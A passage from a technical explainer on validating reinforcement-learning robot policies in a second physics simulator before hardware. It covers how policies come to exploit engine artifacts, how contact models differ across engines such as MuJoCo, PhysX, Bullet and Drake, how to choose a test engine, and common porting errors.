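# Cross-engine validation of robot policies: testing in a second physics simulator before hardware

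## What cross-engine validation is and why a policy can depend on one engine

Cross-engine validation takes a robot controller trained in one physics simulator and runs it, without further training, in a second simulator that computes motion and collisions differently. If the robot still walks, flies or grasps there, its behaviour probably does not depend on peculiarities of the first simulator. If it fails, engineers should find out why before running the controller on a real robot, which could be damaged. The literature mostly calls this sim-to-sim or sim2sim transfer, a name that also covers two other practices.

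### Policies, engines and contact

The controller is a policy: a function, usually a neural network, that takes in what the robot senses (joint angles, body tilt) and puts out an action, such as a target angle for each joint. Reinforcement learning finds the policy by trial and error. The designer writes a reward, a number computed at every step of a trial, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of it. For a simulated hopping leg, Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, use the leg's forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, plus a constant. They write the quantity that training maximizes as

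J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with sₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ).

Here π is the policy, sₜ the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, aₜ the action, r the reward, and γ a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. The transition function P gives the next state from the current state and action.

On a real robot, P comes from the physical world, but in simulation it comes from a physics engine, a program such as MuJoCo, PhysX, Bullet or DART that computes how bodies move and collide. A simulator, such as Isaac Sim or Webots, combines an engine with robot models, sensors and an interface. The engine advances time in small steps, called time steps, whose sizes vary widely. In *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) ran the same robot arm with a step of 0.01 seconds in PyBullet, which uses the Bullet engine, and 0.0001 seconds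 in MuJoCo.

Jumping from one time step to the next causes problems at contact. A foot may be above the floor at one step and partly inside it at the next, and the engine then has to separate them. The contact solver does this by computing the forces that keep bodies apart and resist sliding. *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (Boeing, 2009) explains why the result is always approximate. A typical solver corrects the deepest point of overlap first, but that correction can change the depth at other points or create new ones, and computing time limits how often the solver can repeat the process. Some overlap therefore often remains at the end of the step, and the engine may overcompensate at the next one with a large impulse. NVIDIA's guide to PhysX has a section on this problem headed "Overlapping objects explode", which is cited in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), a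 paper on contact artifacts in robot benchmarks.

Such an impulse is an engine artifact, meaning motion or force that comes from the numerical method or its settings rather than from the physics the engine should represent.

### How training comes to depend on one engine

In the formula above, P comes only from the training engine. A metre gained through a simulation artifact therefore adds as much to J as a metre gained through realistic pushing. Boeing contrasts automated search with a skilled engineer, who can recognise an unrealistic simulation result from experience and change the design. The search has no such experience, and it tries thousands of candidates, so it has many chances to come across the engine's errors.

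In an invented example, a one-legged robot earns reward for forward speed. Its engine uses a time step of 5 milliseconds, so a foot coming down at 2 metres per second moves 10 millimetres per step and can sink almost that far into the floor before the engine detects the overlap. Suppose the engine clears the overlap within one step by giving the foot the upward speed needed, which can be almost 2 metres per second, and the foot keeps that speed afterwards. The foot can then rebound almost as fast as it landed without any work from the motors, whereas on a hard real floor with no bounce it would stop. One candidate policy lands softly, pushes off with its leg and travels at 1 metre per second. Another stamps, timed so that the foot sinks as deep as possible, and travels at 1.5 metres per second, so training favours it. In a second engine, which returns the foot to the surface without giving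 it any speed, the soft-landing policy still travels at about 1 metre per second, but the stamping policy comes to a stop.

Simulated robots have learned to exploit errors in physics engines. Boeing describes evolved two-legged walkers that drove a foot deep into the ground and used the correcting impulse to move forwards or upwards. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, report that simulated robots commonly "explode" because separating their joints lets the main body travel at high speed. More recently, *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning agents in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab training framework that succeeded at their tasks through simulator-specific artifacts, although the underlying dynamics were physically implausible.

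These are engine exploits, behaviour that earns reward by relying on an artifact. A policy can also depend on an engine without exploiting anything. Boeing gives the example of the moment a foot strikes the ground. In one simulator, with everything else equal, that moment is always the same, and a controller can come to rely on its exact timing. A second simulator with air resistance, a different integrator (the routine that turns accelerations into motion) or a finer collision check shifts the moment slightly, and the controller may trip. This dependence is harder to spot on video than an exploding robot, which makes it, if anything, a better reason than exploits for running the test.

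Engine artifacts are only one part of the reality gap, the differences between simulation and the world that make a policy that succeeds in simulation fail on hardware. Collins and colleagues also list motors (torque characteristics, slack in the gears), sensors (noise, delay, faults) and timing. The gap can be large. In *DEXTERA* (2026), one policy closed a laptop in 96% of simulated trials and in 30% of trials on the physical robot. Those two rates alone are not enough to determine how much of the drop the engine caused.

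The usual remedy is domain randomization, which varies quantities such as mass and friction in simulation during training so that the policy has to tolerate a range of them. In *H2-COMPACT*, Bethala, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught a humanoid to carry loads together with a person. They changed the ground contact properties and the robot's base mass at the start of each episode, and also applied external pushes. Choosing the ranges takes judgement. Yu and colleagues note that too wide a range can produce an overcautious policy or none at all, while too narrow a range leaves the policy unprepared.

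Randomization of this kind can disrupt the more fragile exploits, but it does not remove the dependence on one engine, because it changes the engine's parameters and not its method. A policy trained with a hundred values of floor friction has still been trained with only one contact solver. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the method by itself in a small experiment. They built the same hopping leg in DART and in MuJoCo, which treat contact, joint limits and armature (the rotor inertia of a motor as felt at the joint) differently. They started both legs from an identical state and applied the same sequence of random actions, and the two legs ended up in notably different states.

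Looking for a better engine to train in doesn't help much either. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tried ODE, Bullet and DART over years of work with legged robots, and found that none notably improved accuracy and all led to reality-gap problems.

### The procedure and the reasoning behind it

Cross-engine validation takes five steps.

1. **Choose.** Pick a test engine that handles the physics the task relies on, such as contact or friction, differently from the training engine.
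2. **Port.** Rebuild the robot model, the settings and the interface code in the test engine. Check with simple experiments that leave the policy out (parity tests) that both engines describe the same robot.
3. **Run.** Put the frozen policy through a set of trials, with the standard for a pass fixed beforehand.
4. **Compare.** Set the results beside those of the same trials in the training engine.
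5. **Diagnose.** Where the two disagree, find out whether the cause is a mistake in the port, an artifact in one of the engines, or a policy too delicate to survive small changes.

The expectation is that behaviour relying on physics common to both engines will still work in the second, while behaviour relying on an artifact of one engine often will not. Contact solvers are the clearest example. Engines use different algorithms to separate overlapping bodies, so Boeing thought it very unlikely that one trick exploiting deep penetration would work in all of them. In *Measuring Transferability in Simulated Robotics*, Celis (2012) argued more generally that every simulation is meant to behave realistically but is wrong in its own way, so behaviours that appear across simulations are more likely to be real. He proposed using the variance between simulations as a proxy for how well a design would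 transfer to a physical robot.

Cross-engine validation depends on two assumptions. The first, which Boeing states explicitly, is that each simulator matches the real world over more of its range than it misses. The second is that the simulators miss in different places. If two engines make the same simplification, their agreement on that point is no evidence that they match reality, and a policy that exploits it can pass in both. Failure in the test engine does not prove that a policy exploits the first engine either, because a policy that exploits nothing can fail when a motor setting is wrong in the port.

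### Four possible outcomes

A policy either passes or fails in the test engine, and it either works on the robot or does not.

| | Works on the robot | Fails on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in the test engine** | Correct pass | False pass |
| **Fails in the test engine** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A false pass can break the robot or injure somebody standing too close. A false alarm makes a team reject a usable policy and perhaps spend weeks retraining to fix a fault that existed only in the second simulation. Which error matters more depends on the robot. A team with a cheap, sturdy quadruped may reasonably skip a test that a team with one expensive humanoid would insist on.

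Only trials on hardware can fill in the table. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, says that performance on the physical system remains the criterion, so every substitute evaluation needs to be checked against it. But teams that use the second engine as a gate run only the policies that passed it on the robot, so they never see a false alarm, where a rejected policy would have worked. They also can't tell whether the gate is useful. If eight out of ten passing policies work on the robot, that supports the test only if fewer than eight in ten of all the candidates would have worked, and nobody can know that without also trying some of the rejected policies on the robot.

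### Three practices that share the name

Papers use "sim-to-sim" for work with quite different aims, and a reader judging a claim needs to know which one is meant.

A second physics engine can be used to filter out bad policies before they reach hardware. Bethala and colleagues trained their walking policy in Isaac Gym, which runs many simulations in parallel on graphics processors, checked it in MuJoCo, and then moved it to a Unitree G1 humanoid. They chose this order because Isaac Gym is fast, while MuJoCo is slower but, in their view, more faithful. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes a longer process for humanoid walking, in which the policy goes to MuJoCo, then to Webots with the robot model and interface used in deployment, and then to the robot. A failure at any stage can lead to changes in the training setup before a new round. For drones, the system in *E2E-Fly* (2026) takes policies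 from a simulator called VisFly to another called AirSim, partly to find simulator-specific biases before a real flight. Sim-to-sim results are sometimes also used as evidence of a method's potential. Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025) take their experiments with *GBC*, a framework for teaching humanoids to imitate human motion, to indicate "strong application potential", which is right only to the extent that passing in a second simulator predicts success on robots.

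A second engine can also stand in for reality in research on transfer methods. To test whether their method could adapt to an unfamiliar environment, Yu and colleagues trained in DART and tested in MuJoCo, adding delays of 8 and 50 milliseconds for two of the simulated robots to make the change harder. Their method searched for the best member of a family of policies by trying candidates in MuJoCo, with a budget of 30,000 samples in several of the experiments. This kind of selection would be ruled out if the second engine were used as a filter, because the engine would no longer provide an independent test of the chosen policy. *SimEX* (2026) uses MuJoCo as the sandbox and Isaac Sim in place of the real robot in two of its tasks; the stated reason is that the many repeated runs would be impractical on hardware. Such experiments measure how well a method adapts but do not show that a particular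 policy is fit for a particular robot.

The remaining practice is training in several engines at once, as *PolySim* (2025) does for humanoids, so that a policy can't consistently benefit from one engine's quirks. This addresses dependence on one engine during training, but an engine used for training can no longer serve as an independent check. A team that trains this way needs a held-out engine that it has used neither for training nor for choosing between policies.

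### Early history

The worry is older than deep learning. Boeing quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought it "a near certainty" that programs that work well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. The phrase "reality gap" comes from evolutionary robotics, which breeds controllers by mutation and selection. Collins and colleagues trace its first use to work that added noise to simulated sensors to keep controllers from specializing in the simulator's artifacts. They treat that work as an ancestor of domain randomization. Nick Jakobi, one of its originators, later proposed "minimal simulation", in which an engineer picks by hand the few features of the simulation that are reliable enough to use and varies the rest.

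In his 2009 thesis, Boeing tried to replace the hand-picking by running the same robot in several engines. The features on which the engines agree can be treated as reliable, and the features on which they differ supply the variation. He wrote a common interface to many engines, the Physics Abstraction Layer, and evaluated thirteen of them, none of which performed adequately in every respect. He then evolved controllers for a two-legged robot and for a small underwater vehicle that had to follow a wall at a distance of one metre. In a real pool, all three underwater controllers evolved in a single simulation lost the wall. The controller evolved across different kinds of fluid model kept its distance, apart from a gap in one run where an instrument gave false readings. The evidence is thin, with two trials for each controller that failed and five for the one that succeeded. Boeing also warned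 that controllers could do well in several engines that modelled the fluid in the same way and then fail in the water. Boeing and Bräunl (2012) presented the approach at a robotics conference in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*.

The work described so far trained policies in several engines. A few years later, Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, used a second engine simply as a filter. He evolved a ball kick for Nao, a small humanoid, in the V-REP simulator, tried it in Webots, and moved it to the real robot only if it also worked there. He wanted to avoid losing time on hopeless candidates and risking damage to the Nao and its surroundings. The kick transferred "with reasonable fidelity", although Collins and colleagues mention that a person had to correct an instability. Nine years later, Bethala and colleagues followed the same sequence with reinforcement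 learning instead of evolution.

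## Choosing the second engine

A second engine can reveal only what it computes differently from the first. Engines differ very little while a robot touches nothing, and *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet on the assumption that all three move a free body in the same way. The differences appear when the robot makes contact. Few engines in common use solve the textbook laws of contact exactly, and they depart from those laws in different places, so the choice of a test engine starts with which of those laws the training engine doesn't solve exactly.

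### The laws of contact and why engines relax them

Let φ be the gap between a foot and the floor, and fₙ the force with which the floor pushes on the foot. For perfectly rigid bodies,

φ ≥ 0, fₙ ≥ 0, φ · fₙ = 0.

The gap cannot be negative, so the bodies do not overlap. The force cannot be negative, so the floor pushes but never pulls. Because the product is zero, there is no force across an open gap. Engineers call the three together the Signorini condition. Coulomb's law then limits the sideways friction force fₜ:

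‖fₜ‖ ≤ μ fₙ,

where μ is the friction coefficient. The forces that satisfy this inequality fill a cone around the contact normal, the friction cone. A foot that sticks can receive any friction force inside the cone, whatever it takes to keep it still. Once the foot slides, friction sits at the limit and points directly against the motion, which takes as much energy out of the slide as the cone allows (the maximum dissipation principle).

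These laws are short but awkward to compute. As Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) explain in *Contact Models in Robotics*, neither law gives force as a function of position and speed. At zero gap, the normal force can take any value from zero upwards, and at zero sliding speed, friction can take any value in the cone. The engine therefore has to solve for all the contact forces together. This problem is not convex, so a solver that improves its answer step by step is not guaranteed to reach the best one. It also often has many solutions. For example, a four-legged robot standing still would stay still whether or not its feet were pressing outwards against the floor.

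Le Lidec and colleagues sort the common engines by which laws they keep.

| Contact model | Used by | Signorini condition | Friction cone | Friction directly against sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | ODE, Bullet, PhysX, DART | Kept | Replaced by a pyramid | Biased towards the pyramid's corners |
| Convex | MuJoCo, Drake | Relaxed when sliding | Kept | Kept |
| RaiSim's own | RaiSim | Kept | Kept | Not always |
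| Full nonlinear problem | Some research solvers | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Besides using the different models described in the table, the engines differ in how accurately they solve those models and how they correct the remaining error.

### How four engines compute a contact

MuJoCo replaces the zero product with a cost that its solver minimizes. The problem becomes convex and has a single answer, which the solver can find quickly. There are side effects. According to MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, a contact can push on two bodies that are already separating, friction may remove less energy than it should, and an object cannot start to slip without also moving slightly along the normal. Acosta and colleagues approximate the engine's behaviour at a contact as

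aₙ ≈ (−kδ − bδ̇) · d(δ) + (1 − d(δ)) · a₀.

Here δ is the depth of overlap, δ̇ is its rate of change, aₙ is the acceleration in the direction of deeper overlap, a₀ is what that acceleration would be without contact, and d is a weight close to 1. The contact behaves much like a damped spring whose stiffness k and damping b the user can set.

The side effects are largest when objects slide. Le Lidec and colleagues note that in the basic convex formulation, a sliding object floats above the surface at a height of Δt · μ · v, where Δt is the time step, μ the friction coefficient and v the sliding speed. With a time step of 5 milliseconds and a friction coefficient of 0.8, a foot slipping at half a metre per second would float 2 millimetres above the ground.

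People disagree about whether this softness is a fault. MuJoCo's documentation defends it by noting that all real materials deform and that designers usually make a robot's contact surfaces soft. Le Lidec and colleagues answer that MuJoCo sets the amount of softness from the robot's inertia, not the material's properties, to make the problem easier to solve numerically. Both points can be true. Real feet are soft, but unless the team fitted the contact parameters to data, nobody has measured how soft this particular foot is.

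Bullet treats bodies as rigid and finds the forces with a projected Gauss-Seidel solver. The solver takes one contact at a time, computes the force that would stop the overlap there if every other force stayed the same, and limits it to the permitted range. After the last contact, it starts another round. Acosta and colleagues point out that Bullet's solver may return an unfinished answer once it reaches a maximum number of rounds, whereas Drake and MuJoCo solve their own, softened equations accurately at every step. Bullet handles any remaining overlap with Baumgarte correction, which adds a term proportional to the overlap's depth to the target separation speed. The maximum number of rounds therefore affects the simulated physics as well as how fast the simulation runs.

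PhysX is also iterative and offers two solvers, projected Gauss-Seidel and temporal Gauss-Seidel. The temporal solver, which Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration* lists as the default, in effect spreads its iterations over smaller slices of the time step. PhysX also has an unusual treatment of friction, described in NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*. It groups contact points into patches, picks at most two points in each patch as friction anchors, and splits the patch's total normal force equally between them. A humanoid's flat foot may therefore touch the floor at eight points but receive friction at only two, so its resistance to twisting depends on where those anchors fall. The projected solver handles friction separately in the two directions along the contact surface, which can make it uneven as an object starts or stops sliding, while the temporal solver handles both directions together.

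PhysX also has a setting that caps the speed at which the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart. For the hypothetical stamping robot, a cap of 1 metre per second would spread the correction over two steps and halve the speed the foot can gain from it. This setting can therefore determine whether stamping is a worthwhile exploit.

For a policy that senses touch, the reported forces matter as much as the motion. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5*, the contact forces PhysX reports can include forces that come only from error correction if it runs too few iterations. A policy that reads foot forces could learn to use these error-correction forces.

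Drake, in the version that Acosta and colleagues tested, makes contact openly springy. The normal force follows a law named after Hunt and Crossley:

fₙ = k · max(0, δ) · max(0, 1 + b δ̇).

With b at 0.5 seconds per metre, the force on a foot sinking in at 1 metre per second is 1.5 times what the depth alone would give, and the force on a foot leaving at that speed is half what the depth alone would give. If the foot leaves at 2 metres per second or faster, the force is zero, so the ground never pulls on it. This version uses a smooth approximation of Coulomb's law for friction, which the next example covers.

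These descriptions can go out of date as the engines change. The version of Drake in that comparison used a solver called TAMSI. By 2023, Le Lidec and colleagues were describing a newer, convex Drake solver that handles the same kind of problem as MuJoCo's but sets contact softness in a more physical way. NVIDIA added an optional springy contact model to PhysX in version 5.1. A claim such as "validated in Drake" or "validated in PhysX" is therefore incomplete without the version, the solver and the contact settings.

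### A block on a slope

A block of mass m rests on a slope of 10 degrees with a friction coefficient of 0.5. Gravity pulls it down the slope with a force of mg sin 10°, or 0.17 mg. Friction can resist with up to 0.5 mg cos 10°, or 0.49 mg, so under the exact friction law the block stays at rest.

Now smooth the law, so that below a sliding speed v₀ of 1 millimetre per second friction grows in proportion to speed: fₜ = μ fₙ · v/v₀. At rest there is no friction at all, so the block starts to move, and it speeds up until friction balances gravity:

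mg sin 10° = 0.5 · mg cos 10° · v/v₀, so v = v₀ · tan 10° / 0.5 ≈ 0.35 mm/s.

The block creeps 21 millimetres in a minute. Doubling the friction coefficient halves the creep but does not stop it, so randomizing friction in training would not remove it.

The creep caused by smoothed friction hardly matters for a walking robot, because a foot that stays down for a third of a second slides only about a tenth of a millimetre. It matters more when a hand holds a cup for a minute. A policy trained with creep may learn to renew its grip every few seconds, while one trained without it may never learn to correct a slow slip. A test engine that smooths friction differently from the training engine is therefore worth looking for when the task involves long holds, but not when it involves only quick steps.

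A steeper slope can test the friction pyramid. The pyramid that Le Lidec and colleagues describe limits each of the two sideways components of friction separately to μfₙ. Along the diagonal, both components can reach their limits at once, so the effective friction coefficient is √2 · μ, or 0.71 instead of 0.5. On a 30-degree slope (tangent 0.58), the block slides under the exact law but stays in place under this pyramid if the slope runs along the diagonal.

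Another engine can underestimate friction instead. The documentation of Genesis, a newer robot simulator, describes a four-sided pyramid that lies inside the friction cone. The four force directions it gives imply a friction coefficient along the diagonal of μ/√2, or 0.35 when μ is 0.5. On a 22-degree slope (tangent 0.40), the block stays put under the exact law but slides along the diagonal under this pyramid. A team whose robot always walks along the x-axis in simulation will see neither this error nor the opposite one, so it is worth rerunning the trials with the whole scene turned by 45 degrees.

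### Two comparisons of engines

Two studies with nearly opposite methods show how much these choices matter. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared five complete engines: Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. They built the same models in each, using only features all five shared, such as hinge joints and simple rounded shapes. The models were a robot arm and hand gripping a capsule, a humanoid that falls over and wriggles, a swinging chain, and a heap of 27 capsules.

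Since nobody knows the correct motion of such systems, they measured how self-consistent each engine was. They ran each engine with a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond and used the result as its reference. They then simulated short pieces of the same motion with larger steps, up to 32 milliseconds, and recorded how far the bodies deviated from the reference. MuJoCo was the most consistent, by orders of magnitude on the robot models. It was also the fastest on those models, but the slowest on the heap of capsules, where ODE was the fastest.

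The gripping test is more informative for choosing a test engine. The controller held the fingers towards a clenched fist while the arm swung about. Erez and colleagues found, to within a factor of two, the largest time step at which the capsule stayed in the hand. It was 16 milliseconds for MuJoCo, 2 for PhysX, 1/4 for ODE and 1/32 for Bullet. Havok was not tested because it lacked a working joint controller. With small enough steps, the grip held in all four engines. Erez and colleagues interpret this to mean that an engine with too large a step is in effect simulating different physics. A grasping policy that drops its object in a test engine may therefore have failed only because of the step size, which can be checked by shortening the step until the result stops changing.

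The ranking should be treated with caution. Erez and colleagues developed MuJoCo, as they acknowledge, and an engine with a wrong contact law could be perfectly self-consistent but still inaccurate. The engines have also changed since the comparison. In 2015, PhysX ignored Coriolis forces, which arise in rotating bodies, and Erez and colleagues judged it unsuitable for accurate robotics for that reason alone. PhysX now offers gyroscopic forces as an option, and NVIDIA's slides *PhysX 4 raising the fidelity and performance of physics simulation in games* present a joint-based representation of robots like the one to which Erez and colleagues attributed much of MuJoCo's advantage. Their method has held up better than their ranking, and a team that has ported its robot to the second engine can repeat the tests in an afternoon or two.

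Erez and colleagues also mention an earlier study that ran a walking controller called SIMBICON in ODE, Bullet, Havok and Vortex and found no significant differences. They thought the controller was so robust that the engine hardly mattered, and they did not expect the same of controllers in general.

Le Lidec and colleagues wrote their own versions of the engines' main contact models and solvers and ran them all with the same collision detection and robot dynamics, so any difference had to come from the contact calculation. The results are therefore about contact models, not about MuJoCo or Drake as users install them. For example, the study's "Drake" solver uses a simpler search routine than the real one.

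In the simplest experiment, a cube slides across a flat floor. With the friction pyramid, the cube veers off course. With the convex model, it bounces slightly, and its energy loss differs markedly from the exact answer. RaiSim's model comes closer but removes too little energy. The full nonlinear problem matches the exact answer but is the hardest to solve reliably. In a test with a 1,000-kilogram cube stacked on a one-gram cube, the solvers that process one contact at a time failed to converge, including the one for the full problem.

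The contact models were also tested on a simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, walking under model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead and so corrects errors as it goes. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of contact model made almost no difference to the robot's speed, because the models differ in how they handle sliding and the feet hardly slid. On ground with bumps of about 10 centimetres and a coefficient of 0.3, the speeds under the convex and RaiSim models differed clearly from the speed under the full model.

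This result matters when choosing an engine because MuJoCo and PhysX differ partly in how they treat a sliding foot, and a test on a flat floor with good grip doesn't exercise that difference. A policy can pass such a test without being tested on the behavior the team chose the second engine to check. The result comes from a planning controller, and a learned policy could be more sensitive or less, but there is no obvious reason why a difference in sliding would affect it when its feet don't slide.

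### New names for old engines

Simulators have multiplied faster than contact models have, as the following lineage shows.

| Product | What it is | Where its contact calculation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | NVIDIA's earlier simulator for training on graphics processors | PhysX |
| Isaac Sim | NVIDIA's full robot simulator | PhysX |
| SAPIEN | Simulator for manipulation, and the basis of ManiSkill | PhysX |
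| MJX | MuJoCo rewritten in JAX for accelerators | MuJoCo |
| MuJoCo Warp | MuJoCo rewritten for NVIDIA graphics processors | MuJoCo |
| Genesis | Simulator with its own code | Own solver, of the same soft-constraint type as MuJoCo's |
| Newton | Framework from NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research | Whichever solver the user selects: MuJoCo Warp, Kamino or others |

Simulators with different names may share a contact model. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim use the same physics engine, and MJX is a reimplementation of MuJoCo with nearly the same physics. Moving a policy between the simulators in either pair can still catch a wrong motor setting or an interface mistake. But success in the second simulator is weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting an artifact of the first, because both may well contain the same artifact.

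Genesis's documentation describes a solver that works in essentially the same way as MuJoCo's. It finds the accelerations that minimize a quadratic cost, with soft constraints and reference accelerations that push overlapping bodies apart. The two programs can still differ in collision detection and default settings, but switching from one to the other is a poor choice for a team that wants a different contact model.

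Newton causes the opposite problem, because one name covers several solvers. If a policy was trained with Newton's MuJoCo solver, MuJoCo is too closely related to count as a different engine family. Kamino, a solver from Disney Research for mechanisms with closed loops, does count as one, even though it is also part of Newton. Isaac Lab can now run more than one engine too, so "trained in Isaac Lab" no longer identifies the engine used.

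Older simulators have the same ambiguity. Eaton transferred a robot kick from V-REP to Webots. Webots uses a version of ODE, and V-REP lets users choose between engines, including ODE, so whether the contact solver changed depends on which engine was selected in V-REP.

### Weighing the criteria

The second engine needs to be able to represent the robot as well as have a different contact model. Acosta and colleagues studied Cassie, a two-legged robot whose legs contain closed loops formed by connecting rods. Bullet at the time had no native support for armature, which matters a good deal on Cassie, so they left Bullet out of the Cassie half of the study. Drake had no native support for closed loops, so they omitted the rods from its model, added their mass elsewhere and replaced one of the loops with a stiff spring. The MuJoCo model included the rods. The two models therefore differed slightly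 even before any contact, and a policy could have failed because of that difference alone.

Some of those gaps may have disappeared since 2021. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* reports that simulations can still become unstable when users close a loop with one of PhysX's general-purpose joints, and suggests smaller time steps, more iterations or the other solver.

Like Cassie, Agility Robotics' later humanoid, Digit, has closed linkages in its legs. Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to train Digit in Isaac Gym for its speed, but Isaac Gym could not represent the linkages. They worked around this by replacing the linkage rods with very stiff virtual springs and adding simulation sub-steps to pull the springs back to their proper length.

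A policy trained on such a robot might well depend on how the springs flex. The team therefore ran its policies in Agility's own simulator, which models the closed linkages and includes sensor noise measured on the real Digit. They used the simulator only to filter out unsafe policies and did not change the network at this stage. Digit then walked outdoors for a week of full-day testing without a fall, using only policies that had passed the filter.

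The team also used the simulator for trials that were too risky for the robot. Its learned controller did considerably better than Agility's on simulated loose planks, but the team did not repeat the comparison on hardware for fear of damage.

Radosavovic and colleagues chose their second simulator for how it modeled the mechanism and matched the hardware. This was sensible for Digit because the linkages were the known weak point of the training model. The drawback of using a manufacturer's simulator as an independent check is that its contact model may be undocumented, or the simulator may be a familiar engine under the company's name. Agility's simulator for Cassie, for example, uses MuJoCo, so a team that trained in MuJoCo would have learned nothing new about contact from it.

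A team that mainly wants to avoid breaking things may reasonably prefer an engine that has been calibrated against the real robot to a more unusual one that nobody has checked, because a policy's failure in the calibrated engine is more likely to mean trouble on the robot. But calibration does not automatically transfer between engines. Acosta and colleagues fitted contact parameters separately for each engine and each object, because parameters with the same name are not physically equivalent across engines.

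The remaining criterion is the time needed to set up and run the tests. Computing time matters little. Training can take billions of simulation steps, but a test of 500 trials lasting 20 seconds each is under three hours of simulated time, which one ordinary processor can simulate overnight even at half real-time speed. The test engine therefore does not need a graphics processor and can use a small time step. Rebuilding the robot in the second engine takes much more of the engineer's time, so an engine for which the manufacturer or an earlier project has already published a good model of the robot can save weeks. Using an existing model also removes some opportunities for error.

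The second engine should first be able to model the robot's mechanism correctly, because a failure on a wrongly built robot is not evidence against the policy. Among engines that meet this requirement, the best choice is usually the one whose contact model differs most from the training engine's, unless a well-calibrated simulator is available and the main purpose is to protect the robot. For a policy trained in PhysX, that means MuJoCo, which Bethala and colleagues chose. For a policy trained in MuJoCo, MJX, MuJoCo Warp or Genesis, it means PhysX or Bullet. Drake is a more doubtful choice for these policies because its newer solver is closely related to MuJoCo's.

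## Carrying the robot and the policy over to the second engine

A mistake in porting the robot model, settings or interface code can make a good policy fall over, and the fall looks the same as one caused by dependence on the training engine. In the NVIDIA forum thread *RL Policy Deployment on Isaac Sim fails*, a user describes a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid that worked in Isaac Lab but failed in Isaac Sim. Both programs use PhysX, so a different contact solver is an unlikely explanation. The user had already tried a shorter physics step and different joint damping, and nobody in the thread finds the cause. The training configuration posted there gives a fair idea of how many settings a port has to reproduce.

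### Bodies and collision shapes

The robot model lists each link's mass, centre of mass, inertia and shape. PhysX-based simulators usually load it from a USD file and MuJoCo from its own MJCF format, so the engineer either converts the file or finds an existing model in the other format. Two models of the same robot can differ, even in their number of joints. The G1 in the forum thread has 37 joints, including the fingers, while NVIDIA's *Sim-to-MuJoCo Transfer* points readers to a Unitree model of the G1 with 29. If the ported robot is too heavy, it sags at the knees and lags behind the commanded speed. If its centre of mass is off, it leans or drifts steadily to one side.

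Collision shapes also cause trouble. Engines often replace a detailed mesh with a simpler convex shape, which can be fatter than the original. Albardaner, San Miguel and colleagues (2024) had to modify the model of TIAGo, a wheeled robot with a seven-joint arm, because its simplified links collided with one another in NVIDIA's simulators (*Sim-to-Real gap in RL*). On a walking robot, this fault makes a limb jerk or stick in certain poses. PhysX ignores collisions between two links that share a joint, but not between links further apart. NVIDIA's *Articulation and Robot Simulation Stability Guide* suggests briefly switching off self-collisions to see whether the problem disappears.

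### Joints and orientation

A policy outputs a list of numbers, and each number's position in the list determines which joint it controls. According to NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases*, Isaac Gym lists joints depth-first and Isaac Sim lists them breadth-first. For a four-legged robot, a depth-first list gives the hip, thigh and calf of one leg before those of the next, while a breadth-first list gives all four hips, then the thighs, then the calves. If the order is wrong, a command for one leg's thigh goes to another leg's hip, and the robot usually thrashes or collapses at once.

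A reversed joint axis can be harder to notice. If it affects only one side, legs that should mirror each other swing the same way, and the robot topples sideways or turns in circles. A joint with a shifted zero position holds a constant offset, which may show up only as a limp.

Simulators usually give orientation as a quaternion, four numbers including a scalar part, w. Isaac Gym puts w last and Isaac Sim puts it first. With w first, an upright robot has the quaternion (1, 0, 0, 0). Code that expects w last interprets those numbers as a half-turn about the x-axis, so the policy receives the readings of a robot lying on its back and reacts violently from the first step. Velocities may also need converting. MuJoCo gives a free-floating body's linear velocity in world axes but its angular velocity in the body's own axes. If training used body axes for both and the ported code doesn't convert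 the linear velocity, the robot walks well while it faces along the x-axis but badly after it turns.

Joint limits cover speed as well as angle. An angle range that is too narrow makes the feet scuff the ground, and a missing angle limit lets a knee fold backwards. The guide gives a default maximum joint speed of 100 radians per second in Isaac Gym and a million degrees per second in Isaac Sim, the latter being effectively no limit.

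### Gains, torque limits and armature

Most walking policies put out target angles, and a simple controller turns them into torque:

τ = kₚ (q₀ + s·a − q) − k_d q̇.

Here q is the joint angle, q̇ its speed, q₀ the joint's angle in the default pose, a the policy's output and s the action scale. The gains kₚ and k_d are the controller's stiffness and damping. In the G1 configuration, s is 0.5 and the default knee angle is 0.3 radians, so a port that leaves out q₀ straightens the legs as soon as it starts.

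Units and names cause most of the mistakes with gains. Isaac Sim's user interface takes gains per degree and Isaac Gym takes them per radian, so entering a per-radian value in Isaac Sim's interface without converting it makes the joint about 57 times too stiff. In Isaac Lab's configuration, "stiffness" means the controller gain kₚ, but on a MuJoCo joint it means the stiffness of a passive spring that pulls towards a fixed rest angle, whatever the policy commands.

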